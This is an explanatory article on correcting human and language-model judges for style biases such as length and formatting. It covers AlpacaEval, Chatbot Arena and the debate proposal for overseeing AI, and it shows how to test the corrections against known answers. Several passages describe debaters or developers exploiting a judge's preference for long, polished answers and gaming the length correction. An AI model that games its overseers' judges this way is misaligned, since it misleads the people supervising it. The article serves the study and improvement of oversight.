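# Testing whether style adjustments improve the judging of arguments

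## What it means to adjust a judge's verdicts for style

A style adjustment is a statistical correction to a judge's verdicts. The judge is a person or language model that reads two competing texts and picks the better one, and the verdict is that choice or the probability the judge gives to each side. Judges react to presentation as well as content, so a text may win only because it is longer, has headings and bullet points, or sounds more confident. These are style features, meaning properties of presentation that one can measure without knowing whether the text is right. The adjustment uses many verdicts to estimate how much the style features influenced the judge, then removes that influence. The judge's original verdict is the raw verdict, and the corrected one is the adjusted verdict.

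Researchers developed the method to rank chatbots. It is also relevant to debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems in which each verdict matters a great deal.

### Debate and its judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposing answers to the same question, and each can attack what the other has written. A judge who could not have settled the question alone reads the exchange and picks a side. The judge may be a person, or a weaker model standing in for one. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so an honest debater can win by pointing to a single flaw that the judge can check.

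Suppose a judge who has not read a long contract must decide whether it allows the tenant to sublet. One debater quotes the clause that forbids it, and the other writes four confident, well-organised paragraphs about what such contracts normally allow. A judge who rewards length and polish will pick the wrong answer, and weaker judges are more likely to rely on these easily seen features. Debaters can also easily add length and polish to an argument for either answer. If developers use the verdicts as a training reward, they teach their models to write in whatever style the judge favours. In a chatbot ranking, this weakness places some models a few positions too high, but in a debate it leads the judge to accept a false answer as true.

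### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a length adjustment for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chatbots. AlpacaEval gives 805 fixed instructions to the model under evaluation and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers and gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark's designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because they had found biases similar to the judge's in human annotators. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers.

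The correction starts from a hypothetical question: what would the win rate be if both models had written answers of the same length? To answer it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\cdot\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

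Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ the baseline, $x$ the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ their answers. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns any sum $s$ into a probability that $m$ wins. A sum of zero gives 50%, and a positive sum favours $m$. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing.

The model term is the gap in general strength between the two systems. The length term divides the difference in length by the typical spread of such differences and passes the result through tanh, which flattens out towards 1 and −1, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from another paragraph. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight of length for that pair of models. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the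 instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how strongly that difficulty affects this matchup. This term is included to make the other estimates more precise, not to remove a bias.

Once the regression has its coefficients, the correction takes one step. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what is left over the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

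The result still has the basic properties of a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%. Adding a term preserves these properties if the term is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the two sides are swapped, so the same method works for other style features.

The regression has 1,189 parameters, and the leaderboard's 128 models and 805 instructions supply 103,040 comparisons to estimate them from. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the older scores.

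Dubois and colleagues also had to prevent developers from exploiting the correction. A developer could shorten a model's answers wherever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would restore the lost points. This trick works because the regression uses only who won and how long the answers were, with no separate measure of quality. Dubois and colleagues therefore put a mild penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards.

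### Chatbot Arena's version

On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method that gives each competitor a strength score and predicts each contest from the difference between the two competitors' scores. Arena's *FAQ* compares it to the Elo ratings of chess players. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then behind the site, added style to this model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, traces the idea to the length control of Dubois and colleagues.

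The formula in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) comes down, for a single contest between models A and B, to this:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} z\big)$$

The scores $\beta$ are the model strengths. The list $z$ holds the differences between the two answers on four style features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The list $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each feature. Dubois and colleagues let the weight of length differ between evaluated models. Arena uses the same style coefficients for all models, so the coefficients describe the voters' taste as a whole.

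LMSYS measures the difference in length as a proportion and then normalises it. With $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the token counts of the two answers, and $N$ for the normalising step:

$$z_{\ell} = N\Big(\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\Big)$$

A gap of 20 tokens matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is about 0.02 of their combined length, but matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is 0.33.

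In the 2024 votes, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A normalised length difference of one unit raises the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. A style coefficient therefore includes part of the effect of correlated features that the regression omits.

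The coefficients also depend on who votes and what they vote on. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found them fairly stable over time in the site's votes from April to July 2025. But *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits the same four features to its own votes, got a length coefficient of 0.169 at one stage of voting, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero, and 0.394 at another.

Style control has since become the default on Arena's leaderboards. *RSI Arena* dates the change to May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* begins in July 2025, too late to record the change, but it is consistent with that date. In August 2025 it announced that the web search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards defaulted to style control. Arena, as the company now calls itself, publishes its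 text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of emotional tone to the list of features, and a measure of confident wording could be added in the same way. In May 2026 Arena added two corrections unrelated to style for votes in a new kind of contest that begins mid-conversation. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Debates have a similar bias, the advantage of speaking first or last.

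### Adjusting the verdict on a single debate

Both formulas rely on a term for the model. Over thousands of contests, the difference $\beta_A-\beta_B$ accounts for one model's answers being better on average than another's, so style has to explain only what remains. Debate experiments often pit a model against a copy of itself so that neither side has the more skilful advocate. The two strength scores are then equal and cancel out. In the AlpacaEval formula, the instruction term also cancels because $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ are equal. Only the length term is left, and setting it to zero, as the AlpacaEval correction does, gives each side a 50% chance of winning every debate, whatever the judge decided.

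This happens because the length-controlled win rate is a prediction from the regression, and the judge's opinion of any particular pair of answers drops out of it. A ranking can afford that loss. In a debate the opinion on this one pair is the whole point, so the correction has to start from the raw verdict and subtract the estimated effect of style:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{adj}}}{1-p_{\text{adj}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{raw}}}{1-p_{\text{raw}}} - \hat\gamma^{\top} z$$

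Here $p_{\text{raw}}$ is the probability the judge gave to side A, $z$ is the difference in style between A and B, and $\hat\gamma$ is the effect of style on this judge, estimated by a regression over many other debates. The judge has to give a probability because the adjustment subtracts from the log-odds, which a bare pick doesn't provide. A human judge would therefore need to state a degree of confidence.

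In an invented example, a judge gives side A 70%, and side A wrote 600 words to side B's 300. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85. The difference in length is 300 of the 900 total words, or 0.33. If earlier debates gave a length coefficient of 1.5, applied to this proportion without further normalising, length contributed 0.5 to the log-odds. Subtracting that leaves 0.35, which converts back to an adjusted verdict of 59%, so side A still wins, but by less. If side A had written the shorter argument and still got 70%, the same correction would have raised its verdict to 79%.

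Now suppose the regression had returned 3.0. The correction doubles to 1.0, the log-odds fall to −0.15, and side A drops to 46%. The verdict has changed its winner, which is called a flip. Everything turns on whether 3.0 is the right number, and with a model debating itself there is reason to doubt it. Let $q$ stand for how much stronger side A's argument really is, as the judge perceives it. Nobody measures $q$, so it stays out of the regression. For a single style feature, a linear regression of the judge's log-odds on $z$ then tends towards

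$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \frac{\text{Cov}(q,z)}{\text{Var}(z)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the judge's own reaction to style. The second part is positive if stronger arguments tend to run longer, for instance because the side with the truth has more evidence to quote. Style of this kind, which goes along with being right, is informative style. If half of the 3.0 came from this source, the judge's own reaction would be 1.5, the fair adjusted verdict would be 59%, and the flip to 46% would be a case of over-correction: the adjustment removed more than the judge's reaction to style. The error can also run the other way. If debaters with weak cases pad them, the second part is negative and the adjustment removes too little.

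LMSYS warned of the same problem in Arena's data, where an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and better. Arena's model scores at least account for the average differences between systems, but the formula has no comparable control when two copies of the same model debate.

### Three claims about an adjusted verdict

Someone who says that a style adjustment improved a judge may mean any of three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

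One possible effect of an adjustment is that the verdicts become less sensitive to style. The natural test is a controlled perturbation, which edits an argument's style and is meant to leave its content unchanged. One then counts how many verdicts flip and records the signed shift, which is how far the verdicts moved towards or away from the edited side. Dubois and colleagues ran a related test in which they told models to write at more or less length, and found that win rates varied less after the correction. This kind of test doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge who answers 50% to everything would pass it perfectly.

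An adjustment can also count as an improvement if it makes the verdicts agree better with people. Dubois and colleagues treated Arena's votes as a "silver standard", and AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to Arena's after the length correction. But Arena's voters also favour long answers, as LMSYS's coefficients show. A developer whose product has to please its users may want the judge to agree with them anyway. In a debate about a question that the judge cannot answer alone, though, people may share the weakness that the adjustment is supposed to remove.

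For debate, the most important claim is that style adjustment makes verdicts correct more often. Testing it requires ground-truth labels, which are answers known to be correct independently of the judge. The claim holds if the adjusted verdicts have higher accuracy, meaning that they pick the side defending the correct answer more often than the raw verdicts do on the same debates. AlpacaEval's judge and Arena's voters can't provide this evidence, because they report which answer they preferred and their preferences aren't checked against known correct answers.

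## Why a changed ranking does not show better judging

When researchers introduced style adjustments in 2024, they offered the new rankings as evidence that the adjustments worked. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. After the adjustment, the ranking of models shifts in the way that informed people expected, or comes closer to a ranking built from human votes.
2. People's expectations and votes are a good guide to which answers are better.
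3. A more accurate ranking must come from more accurate verdicts.

If all of these claims hold, the adjusted verdicts are better than the raw ones. The 2024 results support the claim about rankings reasonably well. Support for the claims about voters and verdicts is much weaker, and the conclusion depends on those two claims as well.

### The 2024 results

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the length correction raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. A typical model went from almost four places away from its Arena rank to about two. A bootstrap, which redraws the data many times to see how much a result varies by chance, gave the improvement a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the conventional 0.05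 threshold for statistical significance.

The models that changed rank were the ones critics of the raw leaderboard would have expected. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, rose, and open models trained with human feedback fell the most. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with the idea that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

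Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced Arena's style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an LMSYS post that opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

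The highest figure, 98.6% agreement with Arena's ranking, came from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model with a fixed baseline on 500 difficult prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* after applying style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

### Shifts in the expected direction

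A style adjustment with a positive length coefficient lowers the scores of models that write long answers relative to those that write short ones. On Arena-Hard's prompts, GPT-4o-mini averaged 668 tokens per answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 567. A length correction was therefore likely to favour Claude whether its coefficient was right or twice as large as it should be, so a shift in Claude's favour doesn't show that the correction was the right size.

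Anecdotal experience is also a poor check on an analysis that it prompted. If many users thought Claude was underrated, a correction that raised Claude's ranking would seem sensible to them even if it raised the ranking too far.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call their own analysis observational, meaning that the regression used the answer lengths that models happened to produce, not lengths assigned at random. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting to deal with unobserved confounders, hidden factors such as step-by-step reasoning that can make an answer both longer and better.

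Two years later, *What Wins a Vote?* applied a formatting adjustment to the French arena, and Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th. The paper concludes that the ranking is sensitive to the adjustment, but that this alone doesn't show that the models that rose have more substance. The ratings before and after the adjustment still had a correlation of 0.985, so even a correlation that high doesn't rule out a large fall by one of the top models.

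### Voters who like long answers too

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use Arena's voters as their standard. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that Arena is probably biased too, since internet users may respond more to surface features than to factual accuracy. In *RSI Arena*, where people compared chat models that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, but we can't tell how many from the votes alone.

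Higher preference scores can also accompany lower quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a negative association between preference scores and scores on safety-critical criteria for answers to clinical cases. Answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost.

If voters share the judge's bias, agreement with them is a misleading target. Suppose that length has no bearing on quality, and that a certain gap in length adds 0.6 to the judge's log-odds and 0.25 to the voters'. The raw judge is then 0.35 away from the voters. Removing the full 0.6 leaves the judge 0.25 away, so agreement improves, but removing only 0.35 would match the voters exactly. An analyst who chose the correction that agreed best with voters would therefore leave the judge with the voters' bias.

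If the voters' reaction is 0.4 instead, the raw judge is 0.2 away from them and the fully corrected judge is 0.4 away, so agreement gets worse even though the correction is exactly right.

This problem can arise with any reference that may share the judge's preferences. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrected a judge for length on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 has ranked seven answers to each prompt. After the correction, the judge recovered 52% of GPT-4's top two answers, down from 58%. Longer answers tended to rank higher in Nectar, and the paper notes that GPT-4 itself rewards detail. The drop could mean that the longer answers were better, or that GPT-4 and the judge both favored length. Measuring agreement with GPT-4 can't distinguish these explanations, because GPT-4's ranking may itself be biased toward length.

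### Two rankings with the same adjustment

Arena-Hard's 98.6% agreement looks like stronger evidence, because style control had already removed some of the effect of voters' taste in style from the human ranking. Agreement is the average score over every pair among 20 models. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models with statistical confidence and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking can't separate them.

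Li, Chiang and colleagues also published figures for other combinations, all using Arena's votes on hard English prompts:

| Judge's ranking | Human ranking | Agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Raw | Style-controlled | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Agreement is 98.6% both when neither side has style control and when both do. It drops only when one side has it. The Spearman correlation is higher when both sides have style control than when neither does, but among 20 models that means a model's rank typically differs by about one place instead of one and a half.

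The match between two adjusted rankings shows that the judge and the voters respond to the models in similar ways once the same style component is removed from both rankings. It can't show that removing the component was correct. If both corrections are too large, they raise the same models with short answers in both rankings, and the rankings continue to agree. In the extreme case, the length correction could be so large that brevity alone decided the order. The two rankings would then agree almost perfectly, but neither would measure the quality of the answers.

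### A better ranking from worse verdicts

Even if the standard were perfect, so that a closer match meant a more accurate ranking, the individual verdicts could have become worse. A ranking adds up wins, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose three invented debaters, A, B and C, meet in ten debates per pair, 30 in all, and exactly one side in each debate defends the correct answer. B writes at great length. The raw judge makes only four mistakes, but all of them give B a debate that A should have won. The adjusted judge makes twelve mistakes. In each pairing, two of them go against one debater and two against the other.

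| | Debates defending the correct answer | Wins by raw verdicts | Wins by adjusted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Debater B | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Debater C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Correct verdicts | | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

The adjustment raises the ranking's Spearman correlation with the true order from 0.5 to 1, a perfect match, but lowers the accuracy of the verdicts from 87% to 60%. The adjusted ranking is better for deciding which debater to trust in general, but the raw verdicts are better for answering the 30 questions.

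A test by Dubois and colleagues shows that a correction can do well on correlation and badly on particular answers. One alternative to their regression averages a model's win rate separately over the instructions where its answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter. This raised the correlation with Arena to 0.95. They then cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The alternative added 40.8 percentage points to this system's win rate, while their regression added 8.5.

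In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary data to order a set of judge models, first by how often each picked the same answer as a human annotator, then by how closely its ranking of systems matched the ranking from the annotators' choices. The two orderings differed substantially, even though both used the same human judgments of the same answers.

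Gao and colleagues also found that ranking agreement falls sharply among models of similar strength. With GPT-4o judging answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, agreement with Arena dropped by 25 points for models about 40 Arena points apart. A high correlation over a whole leaderboard therefore depends heavily on easy comparisons between strong and weak models. When a model debates a copy of itself, there is only one competitor, so there is no ranking to compare.

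### Later comparisons with benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 compared adjusted human ratings with benchmarks rather than with more votes, which avoids using one group of voters to validate another. Neither found that the adjustment helped.

*RSI Arena* rated ten models from human votes, with and without style control, and compared both sets of ratings with a score built from 12 capability benchmarks. Style control narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest ratings from 365 points to 208 and raised the lowest-rated model by 91 points, though that model stayed last. The rank correlation with the benchmark score was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. With only ten models, a difference that small is no evidence for or against the adjustment.

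*What Wins a Vote?* has far more data, with 137,293 votes in all and 116 models in its rankings. Its full adjustment covers formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and it moves 36 models by at least ten places. Comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measures capability better. The authors recommend publishing both rankings side by side so readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation.

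These results don't prove that the adjustments failed, because benchmarks leave out much of what people want from an answer. *RSI Arena* found that, before style control, the human ratings correlated most strongly with WildBench, where a language model grades chat answers. That correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.10 for the mathematics competition AIME. This could be because the language model and the human raters both favor long, detailed answers, or because they agree on what makes a reply useful. The correlation with SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, was 0.82, so the human ratings also reflected some skills.

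### Questions without a correct answer

The best defence of human votes is that many tasks have no other measure of quality. No answer key exists for a letter of condolence or a summary meant for a particular reader. *SciArena* (2025) takes this position for scientific tasks that are based on the research literature and have no verifiable answer. It ranks models by pairwise votes, with a control for style. For such tasks, a better response is largely one that the people it is for prefer, so matching their votes is a reasonable goal.

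But if preference is the standard, the case for removing style is weaker. A reader may want headings because they make an answer easier to use. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the data behind the French arena, says that the effect of style is difficult to disentangle from genuine preference. Adjusting for style may therefore remove part of what the voters were asked to report. A higher correlation can't show whether to make the adjustment, because that depends on what the ranking is for.

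Even when human preference is the standard, a better test than comparing rankings is to collect votes on pairs of answers that the regression has not used, and count how often the raw and adjusted verdicts each match the voter's choice. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in this count, as they can in a ranking. The count still can't detect a bias that the judge and the voters share, so it measures only agreement with people. That may be enough for a debate about whether a lease is fair to the tenant, but not for one about whether the lease allows subletting, which depends on the contract.

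## Testing accuracy on questions with known answers

For questions like the one about subletting, an answer key can replace the voter's choice in that count. Its labels don't depend on anyone's taste, so a bias the judge shares with voters shows up as a mistake.

### Running the test on debates

The test has six steps:

1. Choose questions with ground-truth labels, each with a wrong answer that a debater can plausibly defend.
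2. Run two debates on every question, giving the correct answer to side A in one and to side B in the other.
3. Ask the judge for a probability before the debate and again after it. The later figure is the raw verdict.
4. Estimate the style coefficients from debates on other questions.
5. Apply the adjustment to the test debates with those coefficients fixed.
6. Compare the raw and adjusted verdicts debate by debate.

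Having each side defend the correct answer in turn matters because judges may favour whoever speaks first or last. If side A always defended the correct answer, a judge who tended to choose A would look accurate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by presenting the arguments on 100 pairs of opposing statements in both orders, which made 200 debates.

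An analyst who fits the adjustment on the test debates can look at the accuracy and pick the features or strength of correction that happen to do best on them, even though the regression itself never uses the labels. Fitting the adjustment and making these choices on other questions prevents this. The split has to be by question, because two debates on the same question share most of their content. If labelled questions are scarce, the analyst can divide them into five groups and adjust each group with coefficients fitted on the other four, so that every debate still serves as a test.

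It also helps to record how often a judge would be right by always picking the shorter argument. If that rule does well on the chosen questions, an overly strong length correction will also do well on them.

### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Suppose the test has 400 debates. The raw verdicts are right in 260 of them and the adjusted verdicts in 272, so accuracy rises from 65% to 68%. The 400 debates divide like this:

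| | Adjusted verdict right | Adjusted verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict right | 246 | 14 |
| Raw verdict wrong | 26 | 114 |

The adjustment left the winner unchanged in 360 of the 400 debates, so these debates add the same amount to both accuracies. The whole gain comes from the other 40, where the adjustment corrected 26 mistakes and created 14. That makes 12 more correct verdicts, a gain of 3 percentage points.

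McNemar's test checks whether a split that uneven could easily be luck. If the adjustment were no better than the raw judge, a flip would be as likely to create a mistake as to correct one, and 40 flips would split about 20 to 20. With $n_+$ for the flips to the right answer and $n_-$ for the flips to the wrong one, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_+ - n_-)^2}{n_+ + n_-} = \frac{(26-14)^2}{40} = 3.6$$

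A value of at least 3.6 would occur by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The continuity correction, a common refinement, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, because flips come in whole numbers. This lowers the statistic to 3.02 and raises p to 0.08. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a comparison of ways to reduce bias in language-model judges, reports the same counts. When Llama 3.3 70B judged 400 pairs of answers in both orders, 26 verdicts changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong.

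Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of 400 debates would give a p-value of about 0.37, because chance differences in how easy the questions were would count as noise. Using the same debates for both verdicts removes that noise. Even with this pairing, a test needs about 870 debates to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the true gain is 3 points and one verdict in ten flips. Soumik puts the smallest gain that 400 pairs can reliably detect at 4 to 5 points, so a non-significant result from a test of that size doesn't rule out a smaller gain.

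### Debates that share a question

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent, but flips in two debates on the same question are not. If the judge reads the same two arguments in swapped order, the longer argument is still longer, so the correction pushes both verdicts the same way and they will often flip together. Forty flips may then provide little more evidence than twenty.

One remedy is to work out the net result for each question. Let $d_k$ be the number of flips to the right answer on question $k$ minus the number to the wrong answer. The statistic becomes

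$$\chi^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_k d_k\big)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

If each of the 40 flips belongs to a different question, every $d_k$ is 1 or −1 and the formula gives 3.6 again. If the flips come in pairs, 13 questions have a $d_k$ of 2 and 7 have a $d_k$ of −2. The statistic is then 144/80, or 1.8, and p rises to 0.18. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the evidence for the adjustment is much weaker when the flips come in pairs.

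Carro and colleagues used a cluster-level version of McNemar's test wherever several judges discussed the same debate. Soumik compared five ways of judging each pair of answers and fitted a regression with a separate term for each pair, so that five correct judgments of one easy pair did not count as five independent successes.

### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy changes only when an adjustment moves a verdict across 50%. In an earlier example, an adjustment lowered side A's probability from 70% to 59%. If side B was right, the adjusted verdict is better, but both verdicts count as wrong.

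A proper score detects this kind of change because it grades the probability itself, and a judge gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The best-known example is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability given to side A and the outcome, which is 1 if A was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. When B was right, moving from 70% to 59% improves the score from 0.49 to 0.35. When A was right, the same move worsens it from 0.09 to 0.17. The analyst averages these changes over all the debates and estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

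An adjustment can also improve the Brier score without correcting for style. A judge that gives 95% to verdicts that are right only 70% of the time will score better if it becomes less confident in all of them. The adjusted verdicts should therefore also score better than the raw verdicts do after the analyst multiplies every log-odds by a single constant, fitted on the other questions. This rescaling ignores style and can't flip a verdict. If the adjustment does no better, its gain came from lowering the judge's confidence.

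Human judges can also supply rough probabilities. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after a debate. Of all the judgments analyzed, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence rating of at least 75. The ratings are therefore informative, but a scale that starts at "not at all confident" doesn't measure probability directly, so the analyst has to convert the ratings to probabilities before subtracting anything from their log-odds.

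### Reward models on RewardBench

The main published tests against labels used chat answers and mathematics, not debates. Of these, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used the method closest to the adjustment described here, correcting the length bias of 33 reward models. A reward model scores each answer, and developers use the scores as a training signal. The difference between two answers' scores serves as the model's judgment of the pair.

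Huang and colleagues estimated what score each reward model typically gives to an answer of a certain length. They used a locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length, so the overall relationship can bend. They then subtracted the typical scores from the actual ones. With $r$ for the actual score and $\hat r(\ell)$ for the typical score at length $\ell$, the adjusted difference between answers 1 and 2 is

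$$\hat\Delta = \big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1)-\hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

This statistical correction requires no retraining or change of prompt. Its main assumption is that true quality is unrelated to length on average.

The test set was RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers, each with the better answer labeled. The labels are largely ratings of quality, not verifiable answers. The score is the average accuracy on four subsets: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The regression raised it by 2.93 points on average. The headline gain of 3.11 points came from a version that deducted a fixed penalty per character before applying the regression. The penalty alone gained 2.18 points. The combined version's effect on individual reward models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22, and four of the 33 models lost accuracy. Models with a stronger preference for length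 tended to gain more, as one would expect if the correction was removing a real bias.

Correcting for length, headers, lists and bold text together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text without length gained 1.86. On another group of 46 models, whose scores are noisier, the gains averaged about 1.6 points. A cruder correction, which averages the scores of answers of similar length, lowered the result for one of those models from 71.5 to 49.9.

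The test departs from the protocol above in a few ways. Huang and colleagues fitted each curve to the same answers they tested it on. This didn't expose the labels, but it let the correction adapt to the test set. The gain of 3.11 comes from the best of ten settings for how closely the curve follows the data, though the worst still gained 2.84. The 33 models judged the same pairs, so their gains aren't independent confirmations. The paper plots how many verdicts each correction reversed, but doesn't separate fixed mistakes from new ones.

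Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on the hard chat subset. The average gain was largest when the correction removed 1.4 times the estimated effect of length, so some of the improvement may depend on how often the shorter answer is correct in the test set.

### Step-by-step mathematics

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems with checkable answers to test a length correction for process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. For each problem, the reward model scored 16 solutions, eight written by a language model and eight longer versions made by repeating steps or rewording them at greater length. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. Accuracy was the share of problems where the top-scoring solution had the right final answer.

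Padding doesn't change a solution's final answer, so choosing the padded version of a correct solution is harmless. Padding reduces accuracy only if it makes the judge rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

The correction subtracts a length penalty from the reward model's score, along with a small second model's estimate of how much of the score comes from wordiness. Zheng and colleagues trained the two models together, using labels for which steps were correct. With solutions from Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% on MATH500, a net gain of 22 of its 500 problems, and from 71.0% to 73.8% on GSM-Plus.

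Most of the accuracy gain seems to have come from the trained parts. The length penalty alone left MATH500 at 44.8% and raised GSM-Plus only to 71.5%. When Zheng and colleagues added the second model but didn't retrain the reward model, accuracy was 48.0% on MATH500 and 72.1% on GSM-Plus. With another reward model and solutions from a smaller language model, this version lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus.

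Zheng and colleagues also tried the locally weighted regression of Huang and colleagues on the same problems. It reduced accuracy from 44.8% to 39.0% on MATH500 and from 71.0% to 69.6% on GSM-Plus. Accuracy also fell on both sets with solutions from each of the two other language models. With Llama's solutions on MATH500, the average length of the chosen solutions even rose from 556 to 591. One possible reason is that hard problems need long steps and get low scores. The regression would then associate long steps with low scores and adjust their scores upward.

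One method gained almost 3 points on RewardBench but lost almost 6 on MATH500. A style adjustment that helps on chat answers therefore needs to be tested on debates before anyone relies on it there.

### Changes of prompt on MT-Bench and LLMBar

Soumik tested remedies that change how the judge is asked. These included a scoring rubric, an instruction to reason step by step, and judging every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and declaring a tie if the verdicts differ. A combined method put the rubric and the reasoning instruction into one prompt and also swapped the order. These methods are alternatives to a style adjustment and do not test one, because none of them estimates the effect of style and subtracts it.

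Soumik tested the judge on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. Each MT-Bench label records which of two chat answers a person preferred, or that the person called a tie. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, so the label is a rating of quality. The figures below show how often the judge's verdict matched the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined method | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined method |
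|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

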